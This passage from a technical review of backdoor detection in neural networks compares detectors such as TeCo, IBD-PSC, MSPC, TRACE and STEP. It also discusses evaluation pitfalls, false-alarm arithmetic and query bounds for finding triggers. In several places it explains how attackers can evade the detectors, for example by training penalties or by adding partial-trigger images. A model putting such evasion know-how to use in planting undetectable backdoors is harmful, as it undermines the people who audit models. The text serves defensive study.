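Liu and colleagues' own detector, TeCo, needs only predicted labels. It measures how unevenly a prediction withstands different kinds of image corruption. The defender applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For each corruption, TeCo records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score means the image is probably poisoned.

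The table shows three invented images with five corruptions each.

| Image | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | Compression | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Poisoned, with a trigger that blur and compression destroy | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Poisoned, with a trigger that survives everything | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last row shows that a trigger no corruption can remove gets the lowest possible score, although STRIP would catch it easily. This weakness in the design fits TeCo's worst result in Liu and colleagues' tests, an AUROC of 0.682 for the BadNets patch on MobileViT, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. On the same kind of network, its AUROC was above 0.91 for blended triggers, WaNet and ISSBA.

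TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 across seven attacks, five data sets and four kinds of network. Hou and colleagues measured 0.923 for WaNet on CIFAR-10, close to Liu and colleagues' 0.915. For the blended trigger, Hou and colleagues measured only 0.675, compared with Liu and colleagues' 0.935.

TeCo needs no clean images to compute its score, but without them the defender has to guess the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly on average. For a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was only 65% even though the AUROC was 0.969, which means the scores separated clean from poisoned images well but 1 was a poor threshold.

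The test can take 75 extra queries per image, which Liu and colleagues call its main limitation. Using only the lowest severity cuts this to 15, and on most data sets the AUROC changed little when they varied the maximum severity.

An attacker who controls training can penalise the network for reacting differently to corrupted clean and corrupted poisoned images. Liu and colleagues argue that this reduces the attack's performance. It did for BadNets, where the lightest penalty reduced the ASR from 95% to 30%. But for ISSBA on CIFAR-10, the same penalty lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, while the ASR fell only from 97% to 92% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. The attacker can't rely on the penalty everywhere, because TeCo's AUROC stayed at 0.91 when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on traffic signs and CIFAR-100.

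*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* describes another label-only detector. It pastes the centre of the suspicious image into up to 30 clean images and counts how many are then given the suspicious image's label, which exposes a trigger near the middle. It also pastes the centres of the clean images into the suspicious one. If the trigger is in a corner, this leaves it in place and the label doesn't change.

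Swapping regions can't isolate a warp, so the detector also adds noise at 16 strengths. In a test with WaNet on traffic signs, clean images kept their labels less and less often as the noise grew. Poisoned images did the same at first, but then kept their labels more often as the noise grew further, probably because the backdoored network gives the target label to any very noisy image, as it may to any very bright one. With 30 clean images and 16 region sizes, the formulas imply 1,440 queries per input, far more than TeCo needs.

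### IBD-PSC: scaling the weights

SCALE-UP loses triggers because pixels have a maximum brightness. Weights have no such limit, so Hou and colleagues scale those instead. Their detector, IBD-PSC, changes the batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks use to keep the signals inside them at a convenient size. Each such layer computes

b = γ · (a − mean) / spread + β

where a is the incoming signal and γ and β are weights learned in training. IBD-PSC multiplies both weights by 1.5. Scaling a single layer can require an unreasonably large factor and gives unstable results, but the effect of a small factor builds up over several layers. In a simple chain of ten layers, a signal could grow by about 1.5¹⁰, or 58 times.

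The defender uses 100 clean images to decide how many layers to scale:

1. Scale the last batch-normalisation layer and measure the network's error rate on the clean images.
2. Add the layer before it, and continue towards the input until the error rate exceeds 60%.
3. If this happens with k layers, make five altered networks, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers scaled.

This procedure finds the point at which clean images start to lose their labels, which differs from network to network. The score of an image is then

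PSC(x) = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

where each p is the probability that one altered network gives to the label the original network predicted. Suppose a clean frog gets 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for "frog". Its score is 0.29. A poisoned image with 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 for "aeroplane" scores 0.98. IBD-PSC flags any image that scores above 0.9.

IBD-PSC's average AUROC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on traffic signs and 0.990 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.998 for the blended trigger and 0.984 for WaNet, the attacks that SCALE-UP detected least reliably on that dataset.

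Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Under its assumptions, a backdoored network gives every input the target label once its internal signals are large enough. If so, IBD-PSC should often flag clean images from the target class, as SCALE-UP does. It flagged 69% of them with WaNet but only 0.2% with BadNets, so the altered BadNets networks must have given those images lower confidence or other labels. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the detector works so well on BadNets.

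An attacker can try to evade IBD-PSC by training the network to classify clean images correctly even when its layers are scaled. In tests on CIFAR-10, this barely affected detection of BadNets, but the AUROC for WaNet fell to 0.819 at worst. Hou and colleagues attribute the method's resistance to its layer selection, because the defender usually scales different layers from the ones the attacker trained against.

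IBD-PSC needs the model's weights, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model, but not the customer of a prediction service. It also needs batch-normalisation layers, so it would have to be adapted for vision transformers, which usually normalise differently.

### MSPC: choosing what to brighten

Pal and colleagues also brighten the image, but only the part where the trigger has its effect. Their method is meant to clean a training set. A company trains a network on all the images it has gathered from outside, then uses that network to find the poisoned ones.

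Their score, MSPC, modifies SCALE-UP's scaled prediction consistency (SPC) in two ways. It subtracts a small constant τ from every pixel, and it multiplies the result by a mask m that is the same for all images. The network then classifies n · m · (x − τ) for every whole number n from 2 to 12, and

MSPC(x) = (unchanged labels − changed labels) / 11

The subtraction keeps more of the trigger below the brightness limit. For example, two neighbouring trigger pixels of 0.30 and 0.20 both reach the maximum of 1 when multiplied by 5. If the defender subtracts 0.15 before multiplying, they become 0.75 and 0.25, so they still differ. The mask deals with false alarms from dark objects that keep their shape when brightened, because the network can't recognise an object if the mask blacks it out.

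The defender doesn't know the right mask or which images are poisoned, and each would help to find the other. Pal and colleagues therefore solve for both together. Let w_i be 1 if the defender marks image i as poisoned and 0 otherwise. They choose the marks to minimise

(1 − w₁) · MSPC(x₁) + … + (1 − w_N) · MSPC(x_N)

using the mask m that minimises

(w₁ · D₁ + … + w_N · D_N) / N + λ · |m|

Here D_i measures how much the network's probabilities for the masked, brightened copies of image i differ from those for the original. The term λ · |m| keeps the mask small.

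The defender alternates between two steps. In the first, the defender keeps the mask fixed and marks every image with a positive score as poisoned. This minimizes the sum, because only images marked clean contribute to it. If three images score 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6, the defender marks the first two as poisoned, and the sum is −0.6. In the second step, the defender keeps the marks fixed and looks for a small mask that preserves the predictions of the images marked poisoned. If most of those images are in fact poisoned, the mask should converge to the trigger. Because the cutoff is always zero, the defender needs neither clean images nor a guessed threshold.

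In these tests, 10% of the training images were poisoned, except for the adaptive blend, where 0.3% were. The last column shows the ASR of a new network trained on the images that MSPC did not remove.

| Data set and attack | AUROC of SPC | AUROC of MSPC | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.832 | 0.951 | 100% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
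| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.503 | 0.953 | 99.9% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.726 | 0.933 | 87.9% | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blend | 0.331 | 0.905 | 90.4% | 12.0% | – |
| ImageNet subset, blended | 0.632 | 0.984 | 93.5% | 0.3% | 89.3% |

MSPC was better than SPC on every attack, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the filtered data has no backdoor. On the ImageNet subset, MSPC missed 6.5% of the images with a blended trigger. The missed images made up less than 1% of the remaining training set, but the backdoor still worked 89% of the time. The 32.9% success rate for WaNet is an average over three networks, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points. One network at 99% and two at zero would give these figures, so the backdoor probably still worked almost every time in one of the three.

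False alarms reduce accuracy here too. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, MSPC discarded about 7,000 of the 45,000 clean images, and the new network's accuracy was 81%, down from 88%. MSPC also did badly on the style-based DFST attack, with an AUROC of 0.575. STRIP was slightly better than MSPC on several attacks, including BadNets and the blended trigger, but it needs clean images to set its threshold and failed on the adaptive blend, with an AUROC of 0.138.

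MSPC doesn't help a defender who can only query the model, because finding the mask requires gradients, and therefore access to the weights. It also requires a large collection of images, some of which carry the trigger, whereas SCALE-UP has to judge the first poisoned image it sees.

### Object detection and speech

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives it a label and a confidence score. A backdoor can make the detector report a person who isn't there or miss a real one, so checking whether a single label stays the same isn't enough. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which uses a separate test for each effect.

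To find ghosts, TRACE faintly blends the picture with about 30 different backgrounds and computes the variance of each object's confidence. An object detector relies partly on context, such as the road around a car, so its confidence in a real object varies with the background, while its confidence in a trigger hardly changes. Confidence is also very stable for stop signs and other standardised objects, so TRACE compares stable objects with reference pictures of their class and ignores those that match.

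The second test uses this stability to find triggers that make things vanish. TRACE pastes stop signs at random places in the picture, in about 50 rounds. On a clean picture, the detector recognises them almost anywhere. Near the trigger its confidence drops sharply, but when a sign covers the trigger completely, detection returns to normal and hidden objects may reappear. A high variance is therefore suspicious in this test, whereas a low one is suspicious in the background test. TRACE combines the two in one score:

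s(variance from the stop signs) − s(variance from the backgrounds)

where s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 object detectors backdoored with seven attacks. It averaged an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, depending on the data set and the type of object detector. TeCo averaged 0.55 to 0.60, and SCALE-UP did no better than guessing. TRACE's AUROC was lower, at 0.75 to 0.85, when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. TRACE needs about 80 queries per picture. It is not a label-only method because it also needs the confidence of every object, although object detectors normally return this.

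For speech, the detector in *STEP* does work from labels alone. It uses two kinds of change that should have opposite effects:

- Mixing the recording with other people's speech should change the label of a clean recording, but a strong trigger survives it. The defender tries three mixing ratios with five other recordings each, and notes how often the label changes at each ratio.
- Adding noise or echo, or slightly changing the speed, shouldn't change who is speaking. A fragile trigger stops working, however, and the label goes back to the true speaker. The defender tries 11 such distortions.

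The defender then trains two anomaly detectors on clean recordings, one for each kind of change, and combines their scores, giving more weight to the detector whose scores vary less on clean recordings. The whole test takes 26 extra queries.

On a network that recognises speakers, the average AUROC over seven attacks was 0.979. At the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, both rates were 4.5%. Testing each half separately shows why the combination helps:

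| Trigger | Mixing only | Distortion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.998 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Echo of a particular room | 0.581 | 0.940 | 0.957 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.977 |

The method also caught every successful attack among 180 recordings that the researchers played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on phones. Its AUROC fell to about 0.92 when they switched to recognising spoken commands with different types of network. In all these tests, 20% of the training data was poisoned, which is a large share. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could design a trigger that passes both halves of the method.

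*STEP* reports an average AUROC of only 0.228 for TeCo, which probably understates what TeCo can do. A score that far below 0.5 means TeCo separated clean from poisoned recordings quite well, but with the two labels swapped. *STEP* describes TeCo as looking for unusually consistent predictions, whereas Liu and colleagues treat inconsistency as the warning sign. If *STEP* tested TeCo with this reversed rule, the correct rule would have scored about 0.77.

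### What a defender loses by seeing only labels

These methods need very different kinds of access:

| Method | What the defender needs besides labels | Extra queries per input |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | Nothing, or clean images in one version | 5 |
| STRIP | Probabilities and clean images | 10 to 100 |
| TeCo | Nothing, though clean images help to set the threshold | Up to 75 |
| TRACE | Confidences and public images | About 80 |
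| STEP | Clean recordings | 26 |
| IBD-PSC | Weights and clean images | 5, to altered networks |
| MSPC | Weights and the whole training set | Not applicable |

To measure how much probabilities help, Hou and colleagues built a second version of IBD-PSC that checks only whether the altered networks predict the same label. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images from non-target classes that each detector flagged.

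| Attack | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC, labels only | IBD-PSC, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 29.0% | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Blended | 19.8% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 28.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 20.7% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight attacks tested | 24.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

If both versions of IBD-PSC use the threshold of 0.9, the label-only version catches every poisoned image that the full version catches, so its only disadvantage is the extra false alarms. When the five networks' probabilities for an image's label average more than 0.9, they add up to more than 4.5. Since none can exceed 1, each must be above 0.5, which makes that label the top prediction in all five networks. The label-only version therefore flags the image too.

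The gap between SCALE-UP and label-only IBD-PSC is much larger than the gap between the two versions of IBD-PSC. Hou and colleagues don't report how many poisoned images each detector caught at these settings, so part of the difference could come from the thresholds. Still, most of IBD-PSC's advantage seems to come from scaling the weights, and only a small part from seeing probabilities. A customer who gets probabilities from a prediction service would gain only that small part, because scaling the weights requires a copy of the network.

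## How far do published detection rates carry over to real use?

Published detection rates probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice. Researchers mostly test on small images, with strong backdoors they planted themselves, and often with as many poisoned cases as clean ones. A real defender would face larger images, possibly weaker backdoors, and a much smaller share of poisoned cases.

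### A review of 183 papers

In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common networks were ResNets, and the most common attacks were BadNets and blended triggers, both from 2017. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported running times.

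The reviewers then tested 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, and five attacks that poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time.

Many defences that worked on the simpler data sets failed on ImageNet. NAD, which retrains a network to remove its backdoor, kept an average accuracy of 62% to 68% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 labels. PDB, which changes how the network is trained, cut the attack success rate on MNIST to below 10% while accuracy stayed at about 99%, but it didn't finish within ten hours on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which searches the training data for a clean subset, worked well on ImageNet.

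Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and they accept that this probably understated how well some of them perform. An accuracy of 0.1% looks more like the result of a badly chosen setting than a basic limit of the method. But a defender can't easily choose better settings, because tuning a defence requires models whose backdoors are already known.

SCALE-UP was the only black-box detector the study tested. The study reviewed the AEVA and DeBackdoor papers but did not include either method in its experiments. It used SCALE-UP as a filter and measured the accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) that remained, not SCALE-UP's AUROC.

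| Data set | Accuracy of clean models | Accuracy with SCALE-UP | ASR with SCALE-UP, 0.5% poisoning | ASR with SCALE-UP, 20% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | About 80% | 62.4% | 48.6% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | About 69% | 20.2% | 78.9% | 99.7% |

If the accuracy counts rejected clean images as errors, SCALE-UP rejected about 22% of the images that the CIFAR-100 networks classified correctly, and about 71% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is close to the false positive rates (FPRs) that others measured on CIFAR-10. If the accuracy covers only accepted images, four out of five accepted images on ImageNet were misclassified. Either result would make the filter useless on ImageNet.

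The ASRs are harder to interpret. If they cover only the poisoned images that passed the filter, they don't show how many SCALE-UP caught. Abad and colleagues also list an ImageNet ASR of 33.4% for models without a backdoor, which looks like an error because it should be about 0.1%.

They also tested three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, that use a model's weights to classify the whole model as backdoored or clean. These caught successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus, a newer attack that leaves the training labels correct. Each test used only ten backdoored models, too few to distinguish a detection rate of 85% from one of 95%.

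### Test designs that make detectors look better

AEVA and SCALE-UP were tested mainly on models with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96%. Evidence on weaker backdoors comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran a competition for detectors with access to the model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests on models that the competition had excluded because their backdoors were too weak. On networks that answer questions about a text, the detectors' AUROC typically fell by less than 0.05. On large language models, four detectors had a perfect AUROC when the ASR was above 95%, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing.

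A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try more than once. If a trigger works 30% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 97%.

Each TrojAI round had its own collection of models, and teams could study examples before submitting a detector. The evaluators later took detectors from three image-classification rounds and tested each one on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the third round, for which it was built, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round. Detectors were especially sensitive to training choices such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which a customer usually doesn't know.

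Tuning a detector on the test data makes the results even less reliable. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists this among ten common mistakes in security research that uses machine learning. Its reviewers examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten in every paper.

A clean model can learn a shortcut that works much like a trigger, for example by associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues report that these "natural trojans" often caused false alarms. Such an alarm may still be useful, since an attacker could exploit the shortcut, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

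TrojAI first scored detectors on their predicted probabilities, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The organisers switched to AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, because many detectors separated clean and backdoored models well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. AUROC makes sense for comparing detectors, but DeBackdoor's results on LIRA showed that a detector with a perfect AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly chosen.

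DetectViT's results show how much the threshold matters. The method looks for unusual attention patterns inside a vision transformer and sets its thresholds using 128 clean images from an unrelated collection. On the BadCLIP attack, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 and an FPR of 0.17% when those images come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. With food photographs, the AUROC is the same but the FPR rises to 8.5%. The main result uses iNaturalist, which gave the lowest FPR of the seven collections they tried.

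Setting a threshold for few false alarms can also show how many attacks a detector misses. *IDEA* tested STRIP on AI systems that operate a computer, with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%. STRIP flagged 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger on the screen, but at most 16.9% of those with any other kind of trigger.

Some tests use equal numbers of clean and poisoned cases, which makes accuracy, and the share of alarms that are right, look much better than they would be if attacks were rare. The detection rate, the FPR and the AUROC are not distorted. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies networks that label every pixel of an image, tests STRIP on 250 clean and 250 poisoned images and TeCo on 500 of each. Both detectors did badly anyway. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) correctly identified 99.6% of dishonest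 cloud providers in a test where half of all providers planted a backdoor.

### What happens when attacks are rare

In its better tests on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP catches roughly 95% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flags roughly 25% of clean ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 inputs at these rates as attacks become rarer.

| Share of inputs poisoned | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
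|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 125 | 79% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 237.5 | 17% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 247.5 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 249.75 | 0.4% |

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the detector raises about 263 false alarms for every attack it catches, so an operator who checked every alarm would soon expect each one to be false.

To find the FPR at which half the alarms would be right, let p be the share of inputs that are poisoned, t the detection rate and f the FPR. True and false alarms are equally common when

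p · t = (1 − p) · f

If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a detector catches 95% of attacks, half of its alarms will be right when its false positive rate is about 0.1%. For nine in ten alarms to be right, that rate would have to be about 0.01%. IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 4.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images from non-target classes. At that rate, only about 2% of its alarms would be right, even if it caught 95% of attacks.

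A defender needs about 3,000 clean images to be 95% confident that a detector's FPR is below 0.1%, even if the detector raises no false alarms on them. Those images also have to resemble the ones the service receives.

This problem is well known in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning that an intrusion detector needs a very low FPR to be useful. Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still had FPRs of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms on live data than its developers expected. They traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks.

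The same arithmetic applies to whole models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a defender using AEVA at its measured CIFAR-10 rates would reject about 50 clean models for every backdoored one.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and attacks may arrive in bursts. An attacker who has found a working trigger may use it repeatedly, so several alarms from one sender are stronger evidence than a single alarm. But SCALE-UP flags clean images of the target class especially often, so a customer who sends many of those would also look like an attacker.

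Combining detectors could also help. Five independent tests, each with an FPR of 25%, would all flag the same clean image only about 0.1% of the time, and would all flag 77% of attacks if each caught 95%. But most input-level detectors rely on unusually stable predictions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Reese and colleagues suggest running a fast, less accurate test first, then a slower, more accurate one on the inputs it flags. With SCALE-UP as the first test, the slower one would still have to run on about a quarter of all inputs.

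### Vision transformers and larger images

Huang and colleagues found that SCALE-UP raised more false alarms on vision transformers. They also tested TeCo and PatchProc, two other detectors that need only labels. PatchProc alters an image patch by patch and checks whether the label changes.

| Attack and data set | Detector | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
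| BadViT, Caltech-101 | TeCo | 78.0% | 61.9% | 0.63 |
| BadViT, Caltech-101 | PatchProc | 90.6% | 18.4% | 0.89 |
| TrojViT, Tiny ImageNet | TeCo | 55.0% | 51.8% | 0.51 |
| TrojViT, Tiny ImageNet | PatchProc | 87.6% | 21.4% | 0.85 |
| BadCLIP, ImageNet-1K | TeCo | 99.2% | 39.5% | 0.89 |
| BadCLIP, ImageNet-1K | PatchProc | 87.0% | 26.8% | 0.82 |

PatchProc was designed for vision transformers and was more consistent than TeCo, but its lowest FPR is more than 180 times the 0.1% needed in the rare-attack example. Even in these tests, where 5% of the images were poisoned, only about one in five of its BadViT alarms would be correct.

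TeCo performed much worse than in its original tests, where its average AUROC was 0.943. The new attacks may explain part of the drop, because they use patches optimised for transformers, and TeCo can miss a trigger that still works after every kind of damage to the image. TeCo also took 1.8 to 4.3 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, while SCALE-UP took less than 0.1 seconds.

None of these three detectors works directly on a model that answers in sentences. Huang and colleagues couldn't use them on LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, because the wording of a caption can change while its meaning stays the same, and there is no fixed list of labels to compare.

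### Testing a commercial service

In all these detection tests, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Someone testing a commercial service doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, so they can't check whether the detector's result is correct.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a consumer protection authority to test a company that trains models for customers. The authority poses as a customer, supplies the training data and specifies the training method. It also trains fewer than 30 clean and backdoored models, and measures how much the company's model differs from the clean ones.

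Berta and colleagues look for semantic backdoors, in which the model gives the target label to a whole category of natural images unrelated to its task. These images contain no added pattern for a detector to find, and they report that general-purpose detectors work poorly on such backdoors. Their comparison included SCALE-UP. Their own method often separated clean and backdoored models completely, but they tested it only on ResNet-18 networks and two ten-class data sets. It also requires control over the training data and method, so it doesn't suit someone who buys predictions from a finished model.

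Label-only searches work on commercial services. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports adversarial attacks on image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. But queries were so expensive that the researchers compared their method with only one other method.

Face-recognition services charge at least $0.001 per query, according to *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper on reconstructing faces from such services. At that price, these would be the approximate costs:

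| Method | Task | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | One model | 200 | $0.20 |
| DeBackdoor, patches only | Ten-label model | 3.2 million | $3,200 |
| AEVA | Ten-label model | 7 to 18 million | $7,000 to $18,000 |
| AEVA, one gradient step | 200-label model | 318.4 million | $318,400 |
| SCALE-UP | 10,000 images | 50,000 extra | $50 |
| TeCo | 10,000 images | Up to 750,000 extra | Up to $750 |

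Apart from the cost, a provider may also block an AEVA scan. *From Head to Tail* notes that a provider can easily spot large numbers of similar requests and cut them off.

A service may also alter an image before classifying it, which can disrupt both methods. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so changes smaller than half a level disappear. If rounding removes AEVA's tiny noise patterns, they no longer affect the predicted label. The defender can use stronger noise, but this makes the gradient estimate less accurate.

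SCALE-UP makes much larger changes to the image, but automatic brightness correction could undo some of them. If the brightest pixel in a dark image has a value of 0.3 and the service always rescales the brightest pixel to 1, the original and a copy multiplied by 3 become identical. Both then get the same label, so the image looks more suspicious whether or not it is poisoned. *STEP* attributes SCALE-UP's failure on speech to a similar mismatch.

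## How many queries does finding a backdoor require in principle?

AEVA probably takes 7 to 18 million queries on a ten-label model, but a better method might take far fewer. Hwang and Seok study the minimum number of queries any method would need. They assume the defender has unlimited computing power and count only queries, each of which returns one predicted label. They show that the minimum depends on both how well each trigger works and which wrong labels the model gives.

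### What counts as finding a backdoor

The task is functional recovery, which means finding any trigger that works, whether or not the attacker planted it. A candidate works if its ASR reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. Requiring the original trigger would be too strict, because *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that patterns that look quite different can activate the same backdoor.

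A method's query budget is the number of queries it needs to find a working trigger with a required probability for every possible model. The optimal budget is the smallest budget of any method. A method may use earlier answers to choose its next query, and may name a trigger it has never tried.

### Random search

The simplest method draws candidate triggers at random, puts each one on some clean images and returns one whose measured success rate reaches the threshold. Its chance of failing is at most

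(1 − ρ)^L + 2L · e^(−2rη²)

Here ρ is the share of candidates that work, L is the number of candidates drawn, and r is the number of images used to test each one. The first term is the chance that none of the L candidates works. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a measurement error puts some candidate on the wrong side of the threshold. The margin η in this term is the minimum assumed distance between any candidate's true success rate and the threshold.

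To keep the total below δ, the defender can hold each term to δ/2, which gives

L = ln(2/δ) / ρ and r = ln(4L/δ) / (2η²)

with both rounded up. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 works, the margin is 0.1 and the defender accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then L = 1,000 × ln 40, or 3,689 candidates, and r = 50 × ln 295,120, or 630 images. The search takes about 2.3 million queries. With a margin of 0.05, it would take about 9.3 million.

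These numbers of queries are enough, but fewer would do, because most useless candidates fail quickly. Suppose working triggers succeed on 90% of images and all others on 10%. The defender could try each candidate on five images and run the full test only on candidates that produce the target label at least three times. About 35 of the 3,689 candidates would reach the full test, and the total would drop to about 41,000 queries.

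The share of candidate triggers that work is a harder limit. If only one of the 65,536 possible black-and-white 4×4 squares works, the bound rises to about 200 million queries. REStore and DeBackdoor avoid this limit by improving triggers that already partly work.

If nothing guides the search, no method can do much better than random guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves exactly like a clean one except on a randomly chosen fraction ε of inputs. A miss rules out only the input that was queried, so whatever rule the defender follows, m queries hit one of those inputs with a probability of at most m · ε. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance of a hit takes at least 950 queries, and 2,996 random queries are enough.

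### Two families of models that look alike

In Hwang and Seok's main construction, a wrong guess can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. The defender knows that the model is one of 48 and has a list of 48 candidate triggers, one for each possible model. Each trigger works only on its own model. The defender knows how every model would respond to every trigger, but not which model they have.

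Two such families are called FAST and SLOW. In both, the first well-chosen query shows whether a model belongs to a particular group of 16 among the 48, so the families differ in the other 32. In this example, the target label is "aeroplane". In FAST, each of the 32 models has a number from 0 to 31, written with five binary digits. Five of the triggers act as probes, one for each digit. A probe makes the model output "car" if the corresponding digit of the model's number is 0 and "bird" if it is 1. Model 19 is 10011 in binary, so its outputs are bird, car, car, bird, bird. From these outputs, the defender can identify the trigger for model 19 without having tried it or seen the label "aeroplane".

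In SLOW, each probe also produces "car" for 16 models and "bird" for 16. It gives "car" for one of the first 16 models and "bird" for the other 15, then "bird" for one of the last 16 and "car" for the other 15. The first probe still halves the number of candidate models, but in the worst case the second rules out only two more and each later probe rules out one.

| Queries made | Models left in FAST, at worst | Models left in SLOW, at worst |
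|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 |
| 15 | – | 1 |

The optimal budgets are therefore 5 and 15. But every trigger has the same success rate on its corresponding model in both families, and if the model is picked at random, every query produces each label with the same frequency in both families. These statistics can't determine how many queries the defender needs, because they leave out which models give the same wrong label.

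If the defender learns only whether the target label appeared, both budgets rise to 47. "Car" and "bird" then both mean "not aeroplane", so each miss eliminates one model. AEVA also reduces the model's answers to hits and misses when it estimates a gradient. The gap between the budgets widens as the family grows. For 1,536 possible models, the budgets are 10 for FAST, 511 for SLOW and 1,535 for a defender who sees only hits and misses.

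The gap remains even if the defender is allowed to fail half the time. SLOW still takes at least 7 queries, while FAST never takes more than 5. The gap also remains when the defender doesn't have to identify the exact model. In a variant where every model has two working triggers, neighbouring models share one, so the defender can stop while two models remain possible. The budgets for 48 models are then 4, 8 and 23.

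### Trained networks and ordinary backdoors

Hwang and Seok checked that real networks can behave this way. They trained families of 12, 24 and 48 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, using 4×4 patterns in the bottom-right corner as triggers. For each family, they put every trigger on one fixed photograph and compared every model's output with the intended one. All 6,048 outputs matched. Each intended trigger had an ASR of at least 99.97% on the test images, and no other candidate reached 90%. The theoretical budgets therefore apply exactly to these networks.

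The networks in this experiment gave these responses only because they were specially trained to, using carefully chosen wrong labels for images with the wrong triggers. An ordinary attacker has no reason to train a network this way, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong labels are equally informative in ordinary backdoored models.

A second experiment suggests that having all the labels may help a search only a little. Hwang and Seok planted ordinary BadNets triggers in 24 networks and ran one search method with all the labels, then with only hits and misses. After 32,768 queries, it had found a working trigger in 89.2% of trials with all the labels and 86.7% with only hits and misses. A better method might make more use of the extra information.

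The attacker's training data mattered far more. For one group of networks, Hwang and Seok added 3,000 training images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing and the correct label. The search never found a working trigger in these networks, with or without the extra labels. The attacker needs no control over training to do this, since these images are simply more data to insert. They remove the partial responses that would otherwise lead a search towards the trigger. (Hwang and Seok developed the search method on the same networks, so its success rates may be somewhat flattering.)

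### What the defender has to know in advance

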